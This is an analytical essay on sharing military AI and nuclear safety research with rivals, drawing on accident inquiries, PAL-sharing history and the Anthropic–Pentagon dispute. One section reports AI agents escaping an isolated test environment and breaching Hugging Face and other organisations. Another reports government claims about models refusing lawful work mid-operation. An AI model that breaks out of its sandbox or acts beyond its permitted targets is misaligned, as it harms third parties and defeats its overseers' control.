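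The kind of risk a threshold limits matters as much as the threshold's level. Suppose a million people regularly fly near the rival's drones, and the drones shoot down an airliner with 300 passengers once every ten years. That averages 30 deaths a year, or 3 for every 100,000 people. This is well within Starr's upper limit, but few governments would accept it. Safety engineers therefore separately assess societal risk, the probability of a single event that kills many people.

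If Khlaaf and Myers West are right about the trend, more armed forces will end up in the last row of the table, fielding AI whether or not anyone helps them make it safer. Shared research would then mostly prevent accidents. But Khlaaf and Myers West also expect low standards to weaken the country that adopts them, since adversaries can exploit unreliable systems. Sharing a method that made a rival's drones more reliable would then remove a weakness the sharing country could have exploited in a war. Their evidence is mainly policy documents and the history of safety engineering, and it does not show what failure rate any commander would accept.

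### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use its AI in fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought the AI too unreliable. Anthropic already supplied the Pentagon's classified networks, but its terms barred this use and the mass surveillance of Americans. In February it rejected US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to remove both restrictions, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a summary in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

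Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. It said AI is not yet reliable enough to be used safely in autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Only the first objection would disappear if the technology improved.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. In March it declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of military contracts. Michael later described the problem more broadly than Anthropic had, complaining in a television interview that the company would not allow its software to be used for managing battles or developing weapons (reproduced on the blog Freedom Bunker as *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

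Government lawyers also argued that a model with built-in restrictions might stop working in the middle of an operation and lead to deaths. The law firm Steptoe summarizes their evidence in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would breach its terms. Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

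In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make important operations fail. They read the relevant law as covering risks without malicious intent, so they did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm.

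In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The exclusion remained in force while the request was pending, and Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

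Anthropic's objection was about models misidentifying targets, while the Pentagon's argument in court was about models refusing lawful orders. Both would welcome research that made target identification more accurate. Research that taught models to refuse dangerous requests more consistently might make them less useful to the military, so a government that shared it with a rival might not strengthen the rival's armed forces.

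The Pentagon demanded the freedom to decide for itself. An official could demand that while agreeing that the models were not ready, so the dispute does not show that the Pentagon was about to field an autonomous weapon run by Claude. The military's actual use of Claude is more informative. It used the model to support operations in the war with Iran, even after the talks with Anthropic had collapsed. Its commanders evidently did not wait for better reliability before using Claude for work in which people make the final decision.

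The case also shows that a supplier's concerns about reliability can hold a weapon back. A supplier may tolerate less unreliability than its customer, so a method that satisfied the supplier could lead it to release a system the customer already wanted. This does not apply if the rival state can compel its companies to cooperate, because then only its armed forces' tolerance matters.

### What Chinese military writers worry about

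For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts on the use of AI in war. The experts were less confident than official statements about China's progress suggest. They worried about collecting and sharing military data, about communication networks that an enemy could disrupt, and about sensors and computing hardware. They also doubted that China could test AI systems adequately or that commanders could trust them.

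Untrustworthy AI was therefore one concern among several, and a foreign safety method would do little about most of the others.

| Obstacle | What a shared robustness method might change |
|---|---|
| Too little usable military data | Little; some methods need additional training data |
| Networks that an enemy can jam | Something, if drones become dependable enough to operate without a link |
| Shortage of advanced chips | Nothing, or it makes the shortage worse, since some defences need more computing power |
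| Slow procurement | Little, apart from fewer repeat trials |
| Doubts about testing and trust | A good deal, if the improvement holds up outside the laboratory |

Solving one problem helps more when the others are closer to being solved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone fleet needs adequate data, networks, chips and reliability, and that each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being good enough. The chance that all four are good enough is about 6 per cent, and a method that solved the reliability problem would raise it to 12.5 per cent. If data, networks and chips each had a 90 per cent chance instead, the same method would raise the overall chance from 36 to 73 per cent. A government might therefore be right that its research will be of little military use to China this year, but the same research could become very useful once China makes better chips.

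Procurement records supplement the experts' writings. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined thousands of contract awards for AI-related work for the Chinese military. Prominent suppliers included state-owned defence companies and research institutes, as well as younger private firms and civilian universities. The military was evidently buying AI before every doubt about it had been settled. However, contracts for research and prototypes come well before deployment, and a commander willing to fund a prototype may still refuse to use it in combat.

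The journal articles are better evidence that Chinese specialists recognise the reliability problem than that it keeps AI out of Chinese units. Academics who want money for research on data or testing have a reason to describe those problems as serious, and writers in a censored press may criticise equipment more freely than they criticise leaders. Many of the articles also date from before the rapid improvement in language models.

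### Whether trust predicts use

Soldiers who don't trust a system may leave it switched off, even if their superiors have bought it. Researchers have tried to measure this trust with surveys and experiments, and the results show that it is a poor predictor of whether soldiers will use a system.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, and its opposite, algorithm aversion (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Participants first identified an aircraft in a picture as their own side's or the enemy's. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and participants could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew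 most. The difficulty of the task and the described competence of the adviser also affected the results.

The experiment measured what people did with advice, which is more revealing than asking whether they trust machines. But the participants were untrained members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake. Professional operators might check the advice more carefully, or they might stop checking it after a long run of correct answers.

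Overreliance can offset a safety improvement. Suppose a drone's software wrongly marks 10 per cent of civilian aircraft as hostile, and its operator catches 80 per cent of those errors. Two per cent of civilian aircraft remain in danger. A shared method cuts the software's error rate to 4 per cent, but the operator now trusts it more and catches only 40 per cent of the errors. The share of civilian aircraft in danger rises to 2.4 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but because of this effect a sender would want to know how the rival trains its operators as well as how good its software is.

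Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, surveyed people closer to the decision. He asked senior officers at the American war colleges about AI-enabled military technology, varying the features of the systems he described. He found what he called a trust paradox, in which officers supported the use of systems they did not trust. One reason to do so is fear of falling behind an adversary who uses them, which resembles Hegseth's motive. War college students are not representative of the armed forces, and officers risk nothing by approving a weapon in a questionnaire.

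Lushenko's result makes it risky to assume that an armed force will hold back from using a system its soldiers distrust. Whether soldiers use a system also depends on their orders, the available alternatives and how their superiors judge them. Hegseth's strategy directs officials to measure how much units use AI and to use those figures to guide future funding. A sceptical officer may therefore use the system anyway if the unit could lose funding by not using it. In that setting, a safety method would make the officer less uneasy without greatly changing how often the unit flies the drone.

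### What public documents may conceal

The public record is incomplete. The Pentagon approved the targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the latest public edition was from 2018. The January strategy has a classified annex of special projects that Hegseth also wants to accelerate. Someone who read only the published directive would have thought the United States more cautious about autonomous weapons than its internal plans suggest.

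Governments also write public documents for an audience. A principle that AI must be reliable may be meant to reassure allies and voters, and a memo about speed may be meant to impress an adversary or hurry a bureaucracy. Neither shows how a colonel will act when a drone fails two of its first fifty trials. Secrecy can also hide cases where reliability did affect decisions, because an armed force that has withdrawn an unreliable system will not want to publicise it.

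A list of the AI systems that commanders rejected after trials, with the commanders' reasons, would show how often reliability was decisive. An enemy could use the same list to learn which weaknesses to look for, so armed forces have good reason to keep it secret.

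## Accident records and who was harmed

An armed force can rarely hide an accident in which its weapon destroys an airliner or kills an ally's pilots, though it can quietly withdraw a weapon that fails its trials. Inquiries into such disasters are some of the best evidence on whether safety research prevents accidents that no side wants. They also show that some failures harm only the side using the weapon, which its opponent may welcome.

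In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an American Patriot missile-defense battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud that killed US soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) reports that Army investigators blamed a timing error in software designed by the contractor Raytheon. The longer the computer ran, the less precisely it tracked missiles. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Correcting the error earlier might have saved the soldiers, but it would also have made Iraq's missiles less effective, so an Iraqi engineer who discovered the error would have had a military reason not to report it.

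A failure like this harms only the user, so it is not a shared accident. A false nuclear warning is a shared accident even if nobody dies, because it could start a war by mistake.

| Failure | Deaths | Victims | Opponent's interest in preventing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot misses a Scud, 1991 | 28 | American soldiers | None |
| Patriots shoot down two coalition aircraft, 2003 | 3 | American and British aircrew | None |
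| USS *Vincennes* shoots down an airliner, 1988 | 290 | Civilians on an Iranian flight | Strong |
| False nuclear warnings, 1979, 1980 and 1983 | 0 | Nobody, though a war would have killed people on both sides | Strong |

The airmen killed in 2003 were British and the Patriot crew was American, but the two countries were fighting on the same side, so the deaths gave Iraq no reason to want a safer Patriot. Harm to third parties gives an opponent a reason to help improve safety only if the opponent cares about them.

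Who an accident harms can also depend on luck. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore after its crew became confused about which station on the ship controlled the propellers. Ten American sailors died. If the tanker had spilled its oil in that crowded shipping lane, the accident would have harmed several other countries too. The Navy later decided to add physical throttles to the ship's touch-screen controls. Throttles help a destroyer avoid collisions but add little to its power to fight, so a rival would gain little militarily by copying the fix.

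### Allied aircraft and an Iranian airliner

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot was effective against Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, counted eight successful interceptions and one probable success against the nine missiles that threatened defended areas. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it.

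The causes differed. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer coded radio signals from their own side, and this identification system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. According to the trade publication Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the loss of the Tornado on a faulty transponder. But the Patriot also tended to mistake aircraft for missiles aimed at its radar, a problem that testers had found before the war and nobody had corrected. For the F/A-18, Ding reports that several Patriot radars close together had followed the same aircraft and produced the track of a missile that did not exist.

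Even a very rare error could have been deadly in these conditions. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that the Patriots engaged. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With three million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce three mistaken identifications. A test with 10,000 friendly aircraft would have a 99 per cent chance of missing an error that rare.

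More reliable identification equipment might have saved the aircrews. More robust software might have too, since the Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks and not for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Either improvement would also have strengthened the coalition against Iraq. Coalition pilots feared flying where Patriots were operating, and they would have flown more boldly with the same missile defence in place.

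The Board's main remedy was to give operators more control over the largely automatic Patriot. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require automatic operation, so this change could make the weapon less effective in some battles. More operator control alone might also have done little to protect the aircrews. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and Ding doubts that even experienced operators had enough time and information to overrule the computer.

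The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 even though the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the plane took off from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain fired two missiles. Admiral William Crowe, the senior US military officer, wrote in an endorsement to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that Aegis had "performed as designed".

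The design made the mistake more likely. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so operators had to compare successive readings to work out whether an aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued for an indicator that would show this directly, but the Navy's ships did not get one. Ding also describes a second possible cause. The computer may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have been told about the wrong plane.

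Greater reliability would not have corrected these faults, because they lay in the design. The problem was controllability, since Aegis did not show the captain the altitude in a form he could use quickly. It is less certain that a better display would have saved the passengers. Crowe thought the altitude report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

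Crowe recommended looking for a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and redesigning the displays to help with rapid decisions. These changes might help a captain spare an airliner, but they would also help him fire sooner at a real F-14. If Iran could have supplied the missing indicator, it would have had to choose between protecting its own passengers and denying the United States a more effective warship off its coast. The laboratory with the drone method faces a similar choice, although Iran would have had more of its own people to protect.

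### False nuclear warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a Soviet nuclear attack. Test software that simulated an attack had fed data into the live display. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. According to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), President Carter's national security adviser was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected no launches.

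A few days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". His message is evidence that a country can benefit from the safety of its rival's equipment. If American leaders had believed the warning, Soviet citizens would have been among the first to suffer.

In June 1980 a different fault twice caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent other command posts test messages reporting zero missiles, and a failing computer chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how bomber crews started their engines while officers looked for the source of the data. The officers soon concluded that the warnings were false because satellites and radars had detected nothing and the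 command posts were receiving different missile counts.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system raised a false alarm, eventually reporting five American missile launches. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), high clouds over an American missile base probably reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which registered the glare as the flames of rising missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking the system's warnings, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and treated the alarm as false.

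These failures needed different remedies. More reliable equipment and procedures might have prevented the American ones. NORAD built a separate test centre, began checking its outgoing messages and stopped sending messages that looked like attack reports with zeros in them. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, judged that these changes should prevent a repeat of the 1979 and June 1980 alerts. The chip had cost 46 cents, but GAO later put the cost of repairing it and improving the test procedures and facilities at more than $16 million. The Soviet satellite needed to be more robust, because the rare alignment of sun, clouds and missile base had triggered its false alarm. A backup satellite watching from another angle later provided that robustness.

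Sources disagree about how much harm the fixes prevented. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alerts had brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the false data. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements could be right, since a bomber could take off too early without starting a war. Forden and colleagues called the 1983 incident "all but disastrous", but one of them, Pavel Podvig, said in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) that nobody would have launched missiles because of that alarm. He said Soviet leaders would have waited for evidence of nuclear explosions on their own territory.

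The dispute affects how much a state should give up to prevent a false alarm in another country. In the gas-field example, the sender had to concede 2 when the rival had little to lose from war. If the sender would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, preventing one false alarm is worth that concession only if the alarm has more than a 1 in 500 chance of causing such a war. A fix that prevents a false alarm every year for decades could justify the same concession even if each alarm were much less likely to cause war.

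The same fixes would also have made a nuclear force more likely to respond properly to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether officers who handled false data well could also handle a real attack that followed a burst of false data, and cleaner data would help them. A more reliable response strengthens a country's threat to retaliate but does little to help it strike first, so a rival with no plans for a surprise attack has little to fear from it.

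Risk compensation could change this. In the late 1970s, American war plans came to include an option to launch missiles while an attack was under way. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, thought this weakened an earlier safeguard, the confirmation that an attack was really happening. Suppose a warning system produces ten false alarms a year, and two independent checks each miss one false alarm in 100. A false alarm then passes both checks about once in 1,000 years. If better sensors cut false alarms to one a year and leaders therefore drop one check, a false alarm gets through about once in 100 years.

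### AI agents that left their tests

Recent failures in AI companies' own tests have also harmed outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped the isolated test environment, and AI agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI said that the breach affected none of its own customers' data, products or services. The main victim was therefore a third party that had no say in how OpenAI ran the test.

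OpenAI had lost control of its agents without realising how serious the problem was. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI staff had noticed models reaching the open internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The company conceded that it could have acted sooner on some early signals. It detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

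Anthropic had similar problems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the company's models had breached three organisations during tests with faulty settings. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems.

Better control over AI agents could have limited or prevented these breaches, but its military value depends on the method. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter access controls and closer monitoring. Copying these precautions would not make a rival's agents better at breaking into computers, though the rival could develop such agents with less risk to itself. A method that kept an agent on its assigned target would be more useful to an armed force. A commander who wants to shut down an enemy's radar may refuse to use software that might also attack a neutral country's hospitals. Research that removed this danger would protect the hospitals and also make the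 commander more willing to attack the radar.

### What the records leave out

Official accounts of accidents can be wrong, especially at first. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's early description of Flight 655 with the results of the investigation. Crowe said the airliner was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. An analyst relying on the first account might have concluded that no safety method could have distinguished the airliner from a fighter.

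Other facts stay secret for decades. The public learned only in 2012 of another false nuclear alert, on 28 May 1980, whose details were still classified then. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its Patriot findings, but the full report is classified. Foreign records are often harder to obtain, which is one reason all of Ding's cases are American.

Even a public inquiry may fail to examine design faults that safety research could correct. Ding counts more than 70 references to the captain of the *Vincennes* in the 153-page investigation report and none to the company that developed Aegis. He argues that the military officers who usually run such inquiries avoid implicating senior procurement officials. Petrov believed that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for equipment the Soviet Union had rushed into service. If inquiries blame operators too readily, they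 understate what better engineering could prevent. But Ding chose his cases to test a theory about software development, so they can't be used to estimate how often software is to blame.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the two Patriot shootings as separate incidents with a few reports attached to each. One of these reports, The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), notes that people had doubted the weapon's reliability long before the 2003 war. A catalogue that relies on press coverage will probably include most airliners that a military shoots down but miss most drones that crash in a desert, and so overstate the proportion of failures that harm outsiders. Readers also can't calculate an accident rate from it without knowing how often armed forces used each system safely, since three accidents would be alarming over 100 missions but a good record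 over a million.

Prevented accidents are even harder to count. Ding's one success story is the American evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when Air Force programmers worked closely with the users of overloaded flight-planning software and repaired it within 12 hours. The airlift continued, but nobody can say how many accidents the repair prevented, and the operation lasted only 17 days.

NORAD's records come closest to such a count. From January 1979 to June 1980, its staff and other command posts held 147 conferences about detections that might have been threats to North America. Only four incidents in 1979 and 1980 led to the next stage, which brought in more senior officers. Two of those involved real objects, a falling rocket body and Soviet missiles launched for training. None reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president. But NORAD kept no record of errors in its own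 computers and communications equipment before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate that these errors happened two or three times a year.

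## What happened when nuclear safety devices were shared

The United States has several times had to decide whether to help another nuclear power make its weapons safer. Faulty Soviet equipment endangered Americans, just as the faulty American computers that Brezhnev complained about to Carter in 1979 endangered Soviet citizens. The United States helped Moscow in the 1960s and again after the Cold War, but it refused to give China or Pakistan the devices that lock a warhead. These decisions are a close precedent for sharing AI safety research with a rival, because a state that received such help could use it in weapons aimed at American cities.

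### What the devices prevent

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that guards against use of a nuclear weapon by a rogue officer, a thief or an ally's soldiers. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, it needs two different codes at about the same time, so nobody can arm the weapon alone. The first PALs, in the early 1960s, were partly mechanical, and later ones are electronic.

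An environmental sensing device guards mainly against accidents. It measures conditions such as acceleration and keeps the weapon disarmed until they match its intended flight. A warhead on a ballistic missile should accelerate at launch, then become weightless, then slow violently as it falls back into the atmosphere. Falling off a lorry doesn't produce this sequence, so the warhead stays disarmed.

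American warheads combine a sensing device with other barriers. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, the firing system contains two independent "stronglinks", switches that block electrical energy until they receive a specific pattern of pulses. A person has to enter the pattern for the first, because the weapon is not allowed to store it. The second lets energy through only when sensors detect the right flight path. Either switch locks if it receives a wrong pattern, such as one from a lightning strike. Other parts, called weaklinks, fail early in a fire or crash, which disables the weapon before a stronglink can fail. The first stronglink distinguishes a deliberate act from stray electricity, but a PAL is needed to check that the person is authorised.

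The standards require that, before anyone sends the signals that enable and arm a weapon, its chance of a premature nuclear explosion be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in any serious accident. At those limits, the chance that any of 4,000 weapons would explode in normal conditions over their lifetimes is about 4 in a million, and 30 serious accidents would add about 3 in 100,000.

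### Always and never

American nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming the tension between these requirements the "always/never" dilemma. A government wants to rule out an accidental or unauthorised launch, but it also wants enemies to believe that it would retaliate even after a surprise attack.

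A PAL serves the second requirement. It does not make a warhead more accurate or more likely to explode on its target, and it can make the weapon slightly less dependable, because codes can be lost and locks can jam. If crews receive and carry out a launch order 95 per cent of the time, and the weapon then works 95 per cent of the time, the order succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A lock that jammed once in 100 attempts would reduce that to about 89 per cent.

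Military planners do make calculations of this kind. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines an instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction assigns a number to the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit a weapon. Some officers have apparently resented anything that might lower that probability. Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had once set the codes meant to lock its Minuteman missiles to all zeros, fearing that real codes would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

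Governments can also choose to loosen their own control over nuclear weapons. A chapter on cyber conflict published by Carnegie, a research institute, discusses President Eisenhower's decision to authorise some nuclear use in advance, in case commanders had no time to ask. A PAL gives little protection against a commander who already has the codes and permission to use them.

The Department of Defense distinguishes reliability, which is about what must work, from safety, which is about how things fail. Safety relies mostly on passive barriers, which nobody has to operate. The two can conflict. For example, some warheads contain an explosive that is very unlikely to go off in a fire or a collision, but it is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind, so designers leave it out of weapons that have no room for it.

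### Four decisions to share or withhold

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding used interviews and archives to study four American decisions about whether to share nuclear safety and security technology. He found that officials judged the benefits of sharing to be greater than the costs in all four cases, but the United States still withheld the technology in two of them.

| Recipient and period | American decision | Technology | Trust between the two sides' experts |
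|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Shared | Simple | Low, but little needed |
| China, 1990–1999 | Withheld | Complex | Too low |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Withheld | Complex | Too low |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Shared | Complex | High enough after years of joint work |

Ding's explanation is based on how complex the technology is. A competent Soviet weapons laboratory could work out the early permissive action link (PAL) if it knew that the Americans were locking their warheads and roughly how. American officials could therefore share the device largely by talking about it, as John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, did in a public speech in December 1962.

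By the 1990s, designers had built the safety devices deep into the warhead. Helping another country install them would require passing on tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers gain through practice and cannot fully write down, so the two sides' engineers would have to work together for a long time. They would also learn a good deal about each other's weapons, since a sensor that recognises a missile's flight path has to fit that missile. Ding argues that states share such technology only when the people involved trust one another.

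American and Russian weapons scientists cooperated and built trust after the Soviet collapse. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, credit this cooperation with reducing the dangers from scattered warheads, badly guarded nuclear material and weapons scientists without enough work. Its success encouraged the heads of the American and Chinese weapons laboratories to start a similar exchange in 1995.

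Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear science, power, safety and security and was eager to learn (Hecker, 2026). The exchange began with workshops in the United States on how China might make its nuclear enterprise safer and more secure. But the first substantial joint project, a demonstration of how to guard and account for nuclear material, took place at a civilian site.

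In 1999 a committee of the US Congress led by Christopher Cox alleged that China was using the exchange to spy. Independent nuclear experts disputed the allegation, but according to Brandt and Hecker it led China's weapons scientists to suspend direct work with the American laboratories. So China, which the exchange was meant to benefit, ended it because of an accusation of espionage, not because anyone had found that safer Chinese warheads would harm the United States.

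Ding's finding fits poorly with a simple theory of relative gains. If fear of strengthening a rival explained the two refusals, officials should have expected sharing to do more harm than good in those cases. But four cases leave room for other explanations, and both decisions to share involved Moscow. Because Moscow could destroy the United States, Americans had a very large stake in the safety of its weapons and little to lose from a marginal improvement in its forces. In the terms of the gas-field example, *L* was enormous, and the damage from a war would have deterred Moscow from exploiting a small gain. Sharing may have been worthwhile in all four cases, yet worth much more effort with Moscow than with Beijing or Islamabad.

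Officials' opinions also don't show what effect sharing had, because officials could judge that a PAL would do more good than harm and be wrong.

### Would safer weapons stand closer to launch?

Feaver has remarked that locks might encourage a country to assemble weapons it had kept in parts. Storing the parts separately is a crude substitute for a PAL, because a thief or mutinous officer who gets only some of them cannot set off the bomb. A government that acquires a good lock may no longer see the need for separate storage. Steven Miller's *Assistance to Newly Proliferating Nations* (1993) raised a related concern, that technical help could make it easier for a new nuclear state to deploy its arsenal. This is the usability effect, and it is also risk compensation where the extra readiness offsets some of the added safety.

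An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what the country would have done without help. Suppose it has 100 weapons, and the yearly chance of an accidental or unauthorised explosion is as follows.

| How the country keeps its weapons | Chance per weapon | Chance for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| In pieces | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Assembled, without locks | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
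| Assembled, with locks | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The locks make an explosion ten times less likely if the country was going to assemble its weapons anyway, but ten times more likely if it would have kept them in pieces and assembles them only because it has the locks. On these figures, even if having the locks made assembly certain, sharing them would reduce the risk as long as the country had more than about a 9 per cent chance of assembling its weapons without the locks.

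Assembled weapons also leave less time to reconsider in a crisis. Arceneaux (2023) warns in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that a state whose lower-level commanders can use nuclear weapons early in a crisis risks unintended escalation. A PAL could lower or raise this risk. If headquarters keeps the codes until it decides to attack, a local commander cannot start a nuclear war alone. But a government that trusts the locks may send more weapons to the front, where it might feel pressure to release the codes early if the enemy were about to overrun the weapons.

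In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, Feaver and Niou (1996) use a series of models to work out what the United States should do about a country that is acquiring nuclear weapons in defiance of international rules. It can condemn the country and hope that it gives the weapons up, attack it, or accept the weapons and help make them safe. Feaver and Niou first note that the rules, by denying such countries critical materials, have the side effect of making their arsenals more likely to be unsafe.

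In the models, the right choice depends on how strongly the United States objects to proliferation, on the country's size, friendliness and tolerance of risk, and on how far its programme has advanced. Feaver and Niou distinguish four stages: before the country has a weapon, when it has weapons but has not deployed them, when it starts deploying them, and when they are fully deployed. The same locks could have opposite effects at different stages. A country with weapons in storage might respond to the help by deploying them, which is Feaver's worry about disassembled weapons. A country that has finished deploying has less left to change, so the help is more likely to prevent accidents without having other effects.

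Feaver and Niou treat a small enemy such as North Korea as a special case, in which each side tries to influence the other through its signals. North Korea wants to ensure that the United States never attacks, whatever the American attitude to proliferation. The United States wants North Korea never to deploy nuclear weapons, whatever kind of country North Korea is. An early American promise of safety assistance would undermine that aim by suggesting that Washington had already accepted deployment.

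After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to give Pakistan PALs. Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 but reportedly stored them disassembled, and some Americans feared that locks would make it readier to deploy them. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes the *New York Times* reporters David Sanger and William Broad, who found that the administration decided it could not provide the devices, although the United States had previously helped France and Russia with sensitive nuclear security matters. They reported that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was an obstacle because it forbids helping states outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is not one of the five. They also reported that Pakistanis suspected any American device might hide a switch for disabling their warheads. That suspicion fits Ding's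 argument about trust, and it would probably have limited what Pakistan accepted even without the legal obstacle.

### What the recipients did next

Soviet forces became readier to launch after the Americans described the PAL. In the early 1960s most Soviet long-range missiles needed hours of preparation, and crews generally stored the warheads separately. By the end of the decade hundreds of missiles stood in silos, ready to launch within minutes. Although the timing fits Feaver's worry, the change is better explained by new Soviet missiles that could hold their fuel for years and by Soviet leaders' desire to catch up with an American force that was already on alert. It is also unclear how much American information contributed to the Soviet locks.

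Russia's case supports the worry even less. It inherited weapons that were already on alert, so their readiness could increase very little. During the years of cooperation, its forces shrank and its missile submarines patrolled less often, mostly because the country was short of money.

The two countries that the United States refused to help built readier forces anyway. Pakistani officials say their engineers developed their own locking codes. In 2011 Pakistan tested Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile meant to stop an invading army, which would be of little use if its crews had to wait for someone to assemble the warhead. China kept most of its warheads away from its missiles for decades, but the Pentagon's recent annual reports describe new fields of missile silos and preparations to launch on warning of an attack. American help might have brought these changes forward, but withholding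 it did not prevent them. Brandt and Hecker observe that China can now build whatever technical safeguards it considers essential.

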